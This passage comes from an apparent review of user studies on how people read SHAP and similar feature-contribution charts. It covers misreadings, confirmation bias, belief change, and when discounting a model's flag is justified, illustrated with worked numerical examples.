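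This is plausible, but the display's design probably helped. Each chart had only five features, and participants had just passed a test on what the colours meant. Someone looking at a waterfall plot with dozens of features in log-odds might be less inclined to add up the contributions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that their design choices may have encouraged some strategies and suppressed others. They also suggest that experts might remember past cases by their pattern of contributions, which none of the students did.

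### When people have to multiply as well as add

In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same team studied a harder kind of chart, which shows one fixed weight for each feature. The reader has to multiply each weight by the feature's value in the case and add the results. For example, if alcohol had a weight of 0.5 and a wine contained 12% alcohol, alcohol would add 6 to the total. Readers of a SHAP chart don't have to do this multiplication, because each contribution already reflects the feature's value in the case.

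In a think-aloud study with 24 undergraduates, some participants tried to do the arithmetic but rounded heavily and skipped features that looked too small to matter. One found the mathematics too complicated to decide cases where the total was close to zero. Others roughly estimated the contributions without multiplying. They remembered whether each weight was positive or negative, looked at whether the feature's value was high or low, and formed an impression of which side was stronger.

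Rawshan and colleagues put both methods into a second cognitive model, CoXAM, which chooses between strategies by weighing expected accuracy against time. They fitted it to the answers of 340 online participants, then looked at each strategy separately. On the wine dataset, the fitted model was right 73% of the time when it skipped the multiplication and 48% when it attempted the arithmetic. On a mushroom dataset, it was right 53% of the time when it skipped the multiplication and 63% when it attempted the arithmetic. The researchers attribute this reversal to the size of the numbers, which made mental arithmetic harder for wine. These percentages describe simulated readers, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of people would be.

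The human results fit the idea that many people ignored the exact numbers. Participants given weights did about as well when the researchers hid the chart as when they showed it. Those given a decision tree did 11 to 15 percentage points better when they could see it. The researchers conclude that weights are easier to memorise. That may be true, but people who used only the signs of the weights would have had little else to remember.

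### Misreading contributions as advice, causes or general rules

People sometimes draw conclusions from a SHAP chart that contributions can't support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a chart for someone applying for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could tell which features mattered most and which had lowered the score. But four also thought the sign and size of a contribution showed what would happen if the feature increased, and three used the signs to decide what the applicant should change.

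One participant reasoned that some features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". The participant confused a feature's contribution with its value, and then took a negative contribution to mean that the value should be increased. But a feature can lower the score because its value is too high. For example, if an applicant's many recent loans lowered their score, taking out more would probably lower it further.

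Some people read contributions as causes in the real world. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how non-specialists use different kinds of explanation, reports that all its participants understood feature attribution intuitively. But one participant, when considering how to improve their health, planned to "target the biggest factors", which assumes that the features most important to the model also cause the illness.

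Another error is to treat the contributions for one case as a general rule, although they depend on that case's other features. One of the nine interviewees was confused because a chart of the model's overall feature importance ranked the features differently from the chart for a single applicant, though the two rankings need not match.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online and showed half of them SHAP charts. The chart could be used to answer four of the ten questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the chart and a brief note were right on 68% of the answerable questions and 49% overall, which implies that they recognised an unanswerable question only about 37% of the time.

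Extra charts did not reliably correct the interviewees, who tended to stick with a favourite chart and use the others to confirm what they already thought. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first explained why the current chart couldn't answer a question and then showed one that could. Among people with SHAP charts, those who had used the chatbot recognised about 73% of the unanswerable questions in a later test without it (again calculated from the published averages). They also did better on the answerable questions, at 80%, so they had not just learned to say "cannot tell" more often. However, they spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of the gain may come from the extra practice.

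People who misread a chart may not notice their mistake. An earlier study of 200 people, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), used charts that showed how important each feature was to a model overall, but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers asked, for example, whether increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk, which such a chart can't show. Participants who gave a definite answer to questions like this were significantly more confident than those who realised they could not tell.

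### Wording for negative contributions

The word "negative" adds to the confusion. If a model predicts the risk of fraud, a negative contribution is good for the customer, but a reader could easily take "negative" to mean something bad. One of the nine interviewees found the SHAP chart so unclear that they stopped using it, and said "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for".

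*Sibyl* (2021), a set of displays for professional screeners, was designed with this problem in mind. It calculated contributions with SHAP but showed their direction in red and blue, and kept the words "positive" and "negative" out of the application and its instructions. It also replaced "feature" with "factor", which the screeners found more familiar. These design decisions show what the team was worried about, but not how much the changes helped.

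Another solution is to describe every contribution in terms of the outcome the reader sees as positive. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) investigated this as one of two changes in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*. For a loan, the chart would always show what moved the applicant towards approval, even if the model had rejected them. It is less clear how to apply this to fraud alerts, where the customer wants the payment to be legitimate but the analyst's job is to find fraud, so the two might want opposite signs.

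The sign of a contribution can also be defined relative to the prediction. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) sorts features into those that support the predicted outcome and those that detract from it, and describes each numerical value separately as above or below average. A reader would see, for example, that an above-average capital gain detracted from a prediction of high income, which makes it harder to confuse the value with the contribution. The drawback is that the meaning of "support" changes with the prediction. Reviewers who see only flagged cases would not have this problem, since every flag predicts the same outcome.

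### Adding up the bars does not test the flag

CoAX and CoXAM both measure how well people work out the model's answer, which a reviewer processing alerts can already see on the screen. The model for the forest data was right about 88% of the time, so a reader who added up its SHAP contributions perfectly would still be wrong about 12% of the time.

The strategies could therefore rank quite differently in alert processing. Relying on a few favoured features was the weakest strategy for predicting the model's output, but a fraud analyst who does so may be using knowledge that the model lacks. Participants in the CoAX study who matched new cases to remembered ones could learn only what the model tends to predict, because they saw its prediction after each training case. An analyst who remembers how earlier alerts turned out has evidence about the true outcome, and can use it to question the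 model's prediction.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues accept that people's strategies may change with the task. They suggest extending CoAX to real decisions by representing two separate beliefs, one about what the model will predict and another about what is true. Adding up the bars informs only the belief about the model. To question a prediction because of its explanation, a reviewer has to check whether an individual bar makes sense.

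## When contributions confirm a belief and when they change it

A reviewer who checks the bars one by one will often find that they make sense. In the invented income case, the reviewer looks at the feature values first, sees a married 45-year-old with a degree, and thinks this person probably earns more than $50,000. The chart then shows +0.14 for the degree and +0.15 for being married. These were the reviewer's own reasons, so the reviewer decides that the model handled the case properly and trusts the flag more.

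However, the match only means that the reader agrees with the model. The person in the earlier example who earned $42,000 would have had the same reassuring chart.

### Reasonable updating and confirmation bias

It can be reasonable for readers to grow more confident when the contributions match what they already believe. A sensible chart makes it less likely that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as an error in the records. The model has also learned from thousands of real cases, so if it treats a degree as a sign of high income, that gives some support to a reader who believes the same. How much the match supports the flag depends on how often wrong flags come with contributions that fit the reader's beliefs equally well.

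Confirmation bias means giving evidence too much weight when it supports a belief, or too little when it contradicts one. Suppose a reader accepts the +0.14 for education as an insight but dismisses the −0.08 for capital gain as a quirk. Both numbers come from the same model and calculation, so the reader needs a better reason to treat them differently than that one fits their belief.

A related mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The degree has already raised both the reader's own estimate and the score. The +0.14 shows where part of the score came from, but adds no new fact about the person.

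To tell bias from reasonable updating, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw the explanation, which is hard to measure in real work.

### Job counsellors who saw familiar reasons

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment at a European country's public employment agency. Counsellors assessed newly registered jobseekers' risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. They saw a model's assessment, kept it or overrode it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three job centres, but not at three others, the screen also listed the six features that had contributed most according to SHAP.

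For a high-risk prediction, the list showed only features that had raised the risk, so counsellors could find support for the prediction there but nothing against it. For a low-risk prediction, it showed only features that had lowered the risk. Counsellors saw contributions in both directions only when the model predicted medium risk.

The researchers did not ask counsellors what they believed. They used a regression to find the seven features that best accounted for the final assessments, including age, past long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They treated these as the causes that counsellors believed in, and counted how many of them were among SHAP's six. With $C$ for average confidence, they then calculated

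$$\bigl(C^{\text{SHAP}}_{\text{large overlap}}-C^{\text{SHAP}}_{\text{small overlap}}\bigr)-\bigl(C^{\text{no SHAP}}_{\text{large overlap}}-C^{\text{no SHAP}}_{\text{small overlap}}\bigr)$$

The second bracket removes any tendency for counsellors to feel surer about these cases anyway. The result was 0.284 points on the five-point scale when the researchers compared cases with at least four shared features to cases with none, but only 0.028 points when they compared cases with at least four to cases with two or fewer. Both results were statistically significant.

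A positive result can occur without SHAP making counsellors more confident overall. Where showing SHAP with little overlap had a significant effect, it lowered their confidence, so part of the gap probably arose because unfamiliar reasons made them less sure.

The measure of belief is also rough. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the seven features may partly reflect the model's tendencies, because counsellors made their assessments after seeing the model's. Their definition of overlap also ignores direction, so a counsellor who thinks the model gives too much weight to someone's age would count as sharing its reason. They assigned whole job centres to the two conditions but tested significance by reshuffling individual cases, which probably understates the uncertainty with only six centres.

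The researchers call the extra confidence unwarranted. They may be right, but their comparison does not include whether the jobseekers found work. Some extra confidence would be justified if assessments were more accurate when the model and the counsellor relied on the same features.

Their hypothetical example shows how the effect could do harm even if the model is unbiased. A model predicts that two job applicants will perform equally well, but according to the explanations, one prediction rests on a PhD and the other on an online certificate. An employer who already believes in PhDs will feel surer about the first applicant and hire that person. A fraud analyst could likewise treat two alerts with equal scores differently because one fits a familiar kind of fraud.

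### Data scientists who explained away odd results

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists, who build models and are supposed to find their faults, would notice a nonsensical explanation or accept it anyway. Some used SHAP to explain a set of boosted decision trees. Others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can see directly how it works.

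In the first study, 11 data scientists at a large technology company explored a model trained on the Adult dataset. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000 to 38, the average. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values, and it made predicted income jump at age 38.

Four of the 11 participants were suspicious of the jump. The dataset also recorded education twice under different names, which can make each version look less important than education really is. Only three participants noticed a problem there. On average, participants found about two and a half of the six issues, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion as finding an issue. Participants still rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7.

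One participant, using the GAM, remarked on the jump at 38 and wrote "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another, using SHAP, compared average values in the data and concluded "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" This participant looked for independent confirmation, which most readers don't do, but the averages and the SHAP values came from the same corrupted records, so they were bound to agree.

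The second study was a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw ordinary charts, and the rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared as the most important and vice versa. Participants who saw the manipulated charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. But the researchers found no significant difference in confidence that the explanations were reasonable, in how many people voiced suspicions, or in how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all conditions, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

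In the written answers, one person with a manipulated SHAP chart listed the jobholder's college education, full-time work, marriage and race, and said that a high income "makes actual sense". Someone with an ordinary SHAP chart had to explain why widowed people would be more likely to earn more, and suggested that "they are more likely to inherit assets". That could be true, but the participant made it up to fit the chart. A reader could also explain the opposite sign, for instance by saying that widowed people tend to be older and retired. Being able to explain the sign on the chart is therefore little evidence that it is right.

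Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single case, and more than half did not understand it at all. Participants with more machine-learning experience rated the model as less ready, though experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27).

Kaur and colleagues asked people to judge a whole model, not a flagged case, so the results do not show how often a reviewer would accept a wrong alert. The survey participants also had no stake in the model's success. Still, fraud analysts seem unlikely to be better than data scientists at spotting a data fault from a SHAP chart, unless the fault concerns something they know about fraud.

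### Two routes to a changed mind

Explanations can also move people away from their first opinion, though this was rare in the reports from the alert-processing experiments. It could happen in two ways, which have different consequences.

In the first, a contribution draws attention to something the reader had overlooked. A teacher may know that frequent absences are a bad sign but miss a pupil's number of absences in a list of thirteen features. Seeing a large contribution for absences changes the teacher's view of that pupil but not of absences in general. The word counts from the second alert-processing experiment are evidence of this kind of attention.

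A contribution can also change what the reader believes about the feature. Someone who thought a capital gain was a sign of wealth might conclude from several SHAP charts that small gains are a sign of modest income. This belief will affect how they judge later cases, including ones with no chart.

Researchers usually can't tell from a single decision whether an explanation changed a person's belief or only directed their attention, so they need to follow people after the explanations are removed. The explanation's influence should last if it changed a belief but fade if it only directed attention.

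### Investors and competitive borrowers

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, used this approach in two experiments. In the first, 607 participants recruited online played an investment game. Each started with 10 units of money and could keep them or lend them to a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the investor ended up with 20 units. If not, the investor ended up with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Investors saw ten of each borrower's traits, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

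Participants first made ten decisions about borrowers on their own. They then made 20 more with a model's prediction of whether each borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw LIME explanations, which showed coloured bars for each trait, much like SHAP's. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without help. Nobody learned the outcome of any decision until the end.

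From the decisions, the researchers estimated how heavily people weighted each trait. These are the changes that they attribute to the explanations:

| Trait | Role in the explanations | Weight while explanations were visible | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong sign against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong sign of repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost irrelevant | −45% | No significant change |

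The percentages for competitiveness look large partly because people gave it little weight to begin with, so the pattern across traits is more informative than the sizes. Participants already thought that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely, and the explanations had a lasting effect in strengthening both views. They had relied most on agreeableness. They relied on it less while the bars showed it to be nearly irrelevant, then went back to relying on it as before. Predictions without explanations caused no significant lasting change in the weight given to any trait.

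The explanations made decisions worse. Participants who saw only predictions made the more profitable choice 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who also saw explanations. In the final stage, when neither group had any help, the figures were 62.7% and 56.5%. The two groups had been almost equal at the start.

Much of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, participants with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, but people who saw the long negative bar for that trait seem to have counted it again.

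The data also gave little support for their suspicion. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time and the others 79.8%, a difference that was not significant. These figures imply that someone who lent to everybody would have been right nearly four times in five, more often than participants in any condition or the model, which was right about 69% of the time. Most participants needed to trust borrowers more, but the explanations gave them a reason to trust some borrowers less.

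This experiment can't fully separate the two routes, because the researchers inferred beliefs from decisions. A participant might have given more weight to competitiveness in the last stage after learning something about competitive people, or just because the word now stood out in the list.

### What property experts believed before and after SHAP

In their second experiment, Bauer and colleagues directly asked 153 people from the German property industry about their beliefs. The participants had almost 14 years of experience on average, and they estimated the asking price per square metre of real flats. The flats differed in only three features: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green.

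The experts first used sliders to set how many euros they thought each feature added to or took from a flat's price. They then estimated the prices of eight other flats without help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values in euros. Afterwards they set the sliders again for the original flats. The average setting moved by €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone, and €299 with predictions and SHAP values. Because the sliders recorded what the experts thought each feature was worth, the larger shift is good evidence that SHAP values changed their beliefs about how features affect the price.

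To measure the pull of the explanations, the researchers assumed that a person's later belief is a weighted average of the earlier belief and the SHAP value:

$$\text{later belief}=a\cdot\text{earlier belief}+(1-a)\cdot\text{SHAP value}$$

They estimated the two weights separately and checked whether the weight on the SHAP value was larger when that value had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief. The table shows the weights for experts who saw SHAP. The second column is the sum of the published coefficients.

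| Experts' earlier beliefs | Weight on SHAP when signs conflicted | Weight on SHAP when signs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Ignoring the other terms in the regression, a SHAP value of €600 would move the average belief by about €180 if it conflicted with what the expert thought and about €280 if it agreed. The difference was significant overall and for confident beliefs, but not for tentative ones.

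The last column is nearly constant. Confident experts gave no more weight than unsure experts to explanations that agreed with them, but less than half as much weight to explanations that conflicted with their view. In these data, the asymmetry among confident experts seems to come more from discounting disagreement than from favoring agreement. The comparison between the two confidence groups is tentative, because a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the difference between their asymmetries.

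Bauer and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as confirmation bias, because someone updating by Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their beliefs. That is true if the person knows how reliable the model is. Someone who doesn't know can reasonably take a strange result as a sign of a poor model, as one would doubt a thermometer that read 40°C in a snowstorm. The experts got no feedback on the model's predictions, so plausibility was one of the few ways they could judge it. The experiment shows clearly that people learn less from explanations that contradict their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they were always wrong to do so.

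Comparing signs is also a crude way to measure agreement. By this measure, an expert who thinks a balcony adds €50 agrees with a SHAP value of €1,000 but conflicts with one of −€50. The researchers repeated the analysis with a stricter definition, based on the distance between the two values, and report that their main findings held.

### Carrying a belief to another market

In their last task, the experts priced a flat in Chemnitz without any help. Chemnitz is a mid-sized city in eastern Germany that was not in the model's training data, and its property market is very different from those of Frankfurt and Cologne. In those two cities, SHAP had shown that a high share of Green voters added about €650 to the predicted price and a low share took off about €610.

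| Help in the earlier stage | Average estimate, few Green voters | Average estimate, many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Prediction | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Prediction and SHAP | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Among experts who had seen SHAP, the gap between the two kinds of district was almost €3,000, more than twice the gap in the SHAP values. Among those who had worked without help, it was about €500. The exact sizes are unreliable because each average comes from perhaps 30 people or fewer, with one estimate each, and the differences for districts with many Green voters were significant only at the 10% level. The direction is consistent with the experts having learned a general rule about Green voters. Most of the effect came from those who had changed their beliefs about Green voters the most.

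The SHAP values described eight predictions in two western cities. Treating them as a rule for another city goes well beyond what they described, but it did no measurable harm here, since the groups' estimates for Chemnitz did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Bauer and colleagues also warn that coworkers in an organisation who start with different opinions may come to disagree more while using the same model, if people mainly absorb explanations they already agree with. A recruiter who believes that women are less productive could take an occasional negative contribution for being female as confirmation, while a coworker without that belief ignores it. The experiments did not test this, but it follows naturally from the asymmetry, and fraud analysts could become divided in the same way over customers' age or nationality.

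Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared people's accuracy, confidence and time with and without explanations, which can show whether explanations raise confidence without improving decisions. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, used a subtler manipulation than the one in the data scientists' survey and showed each participant both the original data and the altered version. The change swapped the labels for longitude and number of households, so that latitude seemed very important to a prediction and longitude hardly at all. Participants then rated how plausible the explanation was. Neither of these newer experiments measured what people believed about the features beforehand, so the property experiment remains the more direct evidence on changes of belief.

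### When a changed belief is a better one

A contribution describes the model, so a reader who changes a belief about the world because of it assumes that the model has learned something true. In the data scientists' age example, SHAP could accurately describe how the model treated 38-year-olds, but a reader who concluded that people earn unusually well at 38 would be misled, because the pattern came from how someone had filled in missing ages.

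Even when the model's predictions are sound, the size of a contribution is a poor guide to how much a feature matters. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a feature that duplicates another. In the two-feature income model used earlier to explain the calculation, age contributed 0.09 and education 0.14. Suppose the records also contain years of schooling, which in this example always matches education exactly, and that SHAP fills in absent features with values that fit the ones present. The predictions stay the same, but the contributions change:

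| Features in the explanation | Age | Education | Years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and education | 0.09 | 0.14 | |
| Age, education and years of schooling | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Education contributes most in the first version, but age contributes most in the second, where the two education features add up to 0.13, slightly less than education did in the first. The first chart would confirm a reader's belief that education matters more than age and the second would contradict it, although the person and the predictions are the same in both. Only three of the 11 data scientists noticed a duplicate of this kind, and a fraud analyst with 54 features would be less likely to notice one.

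Versions of SHAP that fill in absent features independently have a different problem: they can run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a doctorate with six years of schooling. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on these artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair. A reader who suspected discrimination but changed their mind because of the chart would have given up a correct belief.

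A SHAP explanation is usually safer when it directs a reader's attention than when it changes a belief. If a contribution leads a teacher to notice a pupil's absences, the teacher can find out why the pupil was away and decide what the absences mean. A changed belief about absences in general is harder to check from a single case, and the teacher may keep applying it where the model's pattern does not hold, as the property experts did in Chemnitz.

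People should sometimes revise their beliefs because of a model. The investors relied heavily on agreeableness, which was almost useless for predicting repayment in a model that was more accurate than they were. They would probably have done better to rely on agreeableness less, but that lesson did not last. The explanations had the most lasting influence on beliefs that least needed correction or needed it in the opposite direction.

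Outcomes are better evidence for such a revision. Wan and colleagues suggest regularly showing decision-makers the features and final outcomes of cases, so that they base their beliefs on results and not only on explanations. In the investment game, a two-line table of repayment rates would have shown that the most competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as everyone else.

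## When a contribution looks wrong: discounting the model

The confident property experts mostly gave little weight to SHAP values that conflicted with their views. People processing alerts can go further. When a feature's contribution pushes the score the opposite way from what they expect, they may conclude that the model is wrong about that feature, take the supposed mistake out of the score, and judge the flag by what is left. Groups did this in the first alert-processing experiment when they "adjusted" the score.

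This reasoning can go wrong in several ways. The reader's belief about the feature may be false. The sign of a contribution may not match the direction in which the model uses the feature. Even if the model has made a mistake, removing the contribution does not usually give the score a corrected model would produce.

### Striking out a contribution

The simplest adjustment is to subtract the suspect contribution from the score, which weakens the flag if the contribution was positive and strengthens it if it was negative. The invented income case, with its score of 0.62 and cut-off of 0.5, allows both:

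| Contribution the reader rejects | Adjusted score | Still above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status, +0.15 | 0.47 | No |
| Education, +0.14 | 0.48 | No |
| Age, +0.09 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hours worked, +0.08 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Capital gain, −0.08 | 0.70 | Yes |

A reader who thinks marriage should have no bearing on pay would reject this flag, while one who objects to the capital gain would accept it with more confidence. By choosing which contributions to reject, a reader who already has an opinion about the case could justify a score as low as 0.16 (without the four positive ones) or as high as 0.70.

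The adjustment is also hard to justify if the model is well calibrated, because its scores already match the outcomes of groups that include people with odd bars on their charts. To raise the estimate to 0.70, the reader needs a reason to think that high incomes are more common among people with this odd bar than among others with the same score.

### Testing the objection to the capital gain

Suppose the invented model uses capital gain in a very simple way and adds 0.05 to the score for every $1,000 of gain, whatever the other features are. The average gain in the background data is $2,100. Kumar and colleagues derive the contribution of a feature in a model that just adds its features together. With $\beta_i$ for the amount the model adds per unit of feature $i$, it is

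$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-E[X_i])$$

For a gain of $500, this gives 0.05 × (0.5 − 2.1) = −0.08, the number on the chart. For no gain, it gives 0.05 × (0 − 2.1) = −0.105. The $500 raised this person's score by 0.025 compared with having no gain. The model treats capital gains as a sign of high income, as the reader thinks it should, so the objection fails. The bar is negative only because SHAP compares the $500 with the average gain of $2,100.

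That average may not be typical of anyone. If nine people in ten have no capital gain and the tenth has $21,000, the mean is $2,100. A gain of $500 is then larger than most people's but still gets a negative contribution.

The adjusted score of 0.70 is what this model would give the same person with a gain of $2,100. A reader who strikes out the −0.08 is in effect crediting the person with $1,600 they never received, even if the reader thinks this corrects an error.

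Rerunning the model with $0 in place of $500 would test the objection directly. The score would fall from 0.62 to 0.595, so the gain must have counted in the person's favour. If the score rose instead, the objection would have some basis.

This is hard to see from the chart alone, because the chart does not show the value at which a contribution changes sign ($2,100 in this model). In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of a model that predicted price categories, people with SHAP charts struggled to find such thresholds. People with LIME explanations, which give a range of values for each feature, did better on one of the study's two questions and worse on the other. The group that objected to capital gain in the experiment by Weerts and colleagues may have been misled in the same way, but that experiment used a random forest, in which the effect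 of a gain can vary from person to person.

### A contribution for a feature the model does not use

Odd contributions can also come from the way SHAP fills in absent features. Marginal SHAP fills them in without regard to the features that are present, while conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given those features. The two methods can give different contributions when features are correlated.

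Suppose a model predicts income from work experience and does not use age at all. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and their correlation is 0.8. The model's output is simply the value for experience, $f=x_1$. One person has $x_1=1$ for experience and $x_2=-1$ for age, meaning a lot of experience for someone so young. These are the average outputs that SHAP uses:

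| Features present | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Experience only | 1 | 1 |
| Age only | 0 | −0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. With age present and experience absent, marginal SHAP averages over everybody's experience and gets 0. Conditional SHAP averages over the experience of people of that age, who have less of it, and gets −0.8. The contribution of age is the mean of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

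$$\phi_{\text{age}}^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12(-0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.4,\qquad \phi_{\text{age}}^{\text{marg}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

The model never uses age, so changing the person's age would leave the output at 1. The conditional version gives experience 1.4 and age −0.4, while the marginal version gives experience 1 and age 0, and both add up to 1. A reader of the conditional chart might mistakenly object that the model penalises young people and raise the estimate to 1.4.

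Both numbers are correct under their own definitions, and researchers disagree about which definition is better. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and others, who think a feature's influence should include the information it carries about other features. That would suit an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. They also cite Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to give credit to a feature that cannot change the output. Marginal SHAP avoids this paradox but relies on the unrealistic combinations described earlier.

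Readers cannot always tell from the software's name whether they are looking at conditional or marginal SHAP values. The original paper defines SHAP values conditionally, but its general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, estimates them by assuming that features are independent, which makes the result effectively marginal. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who tested eight variants, describe the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

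### A feature that only corrects another feature

A suppressor is a feature that improves a prediction by cancelling out noise in another feature, even if it has no relationship with the outcome itself. Suppose a model estimates the weight of flour in a bowl from the reading on the kitchen scales and the weight of the empty bowl. On average, the flour weighs 500 g and the bowl weighs 300 g, so the average reading is 800 g. Today the scales read 1,000 g and the bowl weighs 400 g, so the model subtracts the bowl's weight from the reading and correctly predicts 600 g.

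Marginal SHAP starts from the average of 500 g and assigns +200 g to the reading and −100 g to the bowl. A reader could reasonably object that heavy bowls do not contain less flour than light ones, so the bowl should not lower the estimate. But removing the bowl's contribution gives 700 g, which is too high by exactly the bowl's extra weight.

Fraud models can contain features like this. A payment of $900 is unusual for a customer who normally spends $50 and ordinary for one who normally spends $1,000. Even if fraud is equally common among both kinds of customer, a good model has to compare the amount with the customer's usual spending. An analyst who knows that big spenders are defrauded as often as anyone else might see that high usual spending lowered the score and wrongly discount the model. Carbohydrate intake plays a similar role in the diabetes model described earlier.

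### No standard rule for interpreting a Shapley value

Kumar and colleagues attribute difficulties like these to the lack of a standard procedure for turning Shapley values into statements about how a model behaves. Without one, people rely on their own idea of what the numbers represent. In the simple capital-gain model, dividing the contribution by the distance from the average gives the amount the model adds per dollar, but this method stops working when features interact.

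One example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever their values. If there are two features, with values of 3 and 0.1, the output is 0.3 and each contributes 0.15. A reader would probably expect the extreme value to have a much longer bar and might take the equal bars as a fault in the model.

Without a rule, people can respond to an odd result either by accepting it or by rejecting the model. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson with a company's data science team, whose managers judged a model useful because its important features matched business intuition. When some features were counter-intuitive, a data scientist reminded the managers that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know. Like the data scientists who explained away planted faults,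 this team had a ready reason to accept the odd features, but another team might have rejected the model because of them.

Supporters of Shapley values had already proposed remedies for some of these problems. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference group deliberately, so that the chart shows why a score differs from that group's scores. In the capital-gain model, a comparison with people who had no gain would change the contribution from −0.08 to +0.025, which would no longer look wrong to the reader. Frye and others use causal knowledge. If one feature causes another, their method can count only the orderings of the features in which the cause comes first.

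Kumar and colleagues find both remedies unsatisfactory, because the first still requires someone to choose the reference group and still runs the model on unnatural combinations, while the second makes the results depend on how much the analyst knows about causes. They accept that Shapley values have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings. A defender could fairly reply that every contribution has an exact definition and is only meant to describe the model. But that doesn't justify discounting the model when a contribution looks wrong, because the contribution would have to show that the model has made a mistake.

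Another criticism is that SHAP values can be inaccurate. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports experiments in which exact Shapley values sometimes assigned importance to features that were irrelevant under a formal definition. The SHAP software's estimates ranked all the features in the same order as the exact values in only about 3.5% of cases. An odd bar may therefore reflect an error in the estimate, even if the model is sound.

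### When suspicion is right

Some models have learned something foolish, and a faithful explanation of such a model should look foolish too. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point by distinguishing faithful explanations, which reflect how the model works, from plausible ones, which fit what people expect.

A contribution may look wrong because the data for that case contain an error. Suppose an analyst is surprised that working hours raised the score in the invented case, and finds that a clerk typed 45 hours when the person works 15. The analyst was right to be suspicious, but removing the +0.08 would still be a mistake, because the resulting score of 0.54 treats the person as if their hours made no difference. If 15 hours would have contributed −0.10 and the other contributions stayed the same, the correct score would be 0.44 and the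 model would not have flagged the person. The analyst should correct the record and run the model again.

Another possibility is leakage, in which the training data include information that would not have been available when the decision was made. For example, a bank might train a fraud model on records that show whether it later replaced the customer's card. Replacements in those records nearly always follow fraud, so the model learns to rely heavily on them. If the model then flags a payment by someone whose card was replaced because it had worn out, a very large contribution from the replacement is a good reason to doubt the flag, and probably the whole model.

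Models can also rely on spurious patterns. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used SHAP to examine online comments that a model had wrongly flagged as toxic. In some, a single swear word or political term had driven the score. A moderator who notices this can read the comment and reject the flag. However, insults also had large contributions in comments that the model flagged correctly, so the moderator has to judge by the context, not by the size of a word's contribution.

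*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that a phishing detector relied too much on the style and formatting of emails. The detector's main failure was letting professionally formatted newsletters through as legitimate. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases would never see these errors. Explanations of such cases are more useful to the model's developers, who can look for the same pattern across thousands of mistakes.

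### How much an odd contribution should change the estimate

Since sound and faulty models can both produce odd contributions, their value as evidence depends on how often they accompany right and wrong flags. Suppose 40% of a model's flags are correct. Reviewers see an odd contribution in 30% of the true positives and 45% of the false positives. For 1,000 flags, the numbers are:

| | True positives | False positives | Share correct |
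|---|---|---|---|
| Odd contribution | 120 | 270 | 31% |
| No odd contribution | 280 | 330 | 46% |
| All flags | 400 | 600 | 40% |

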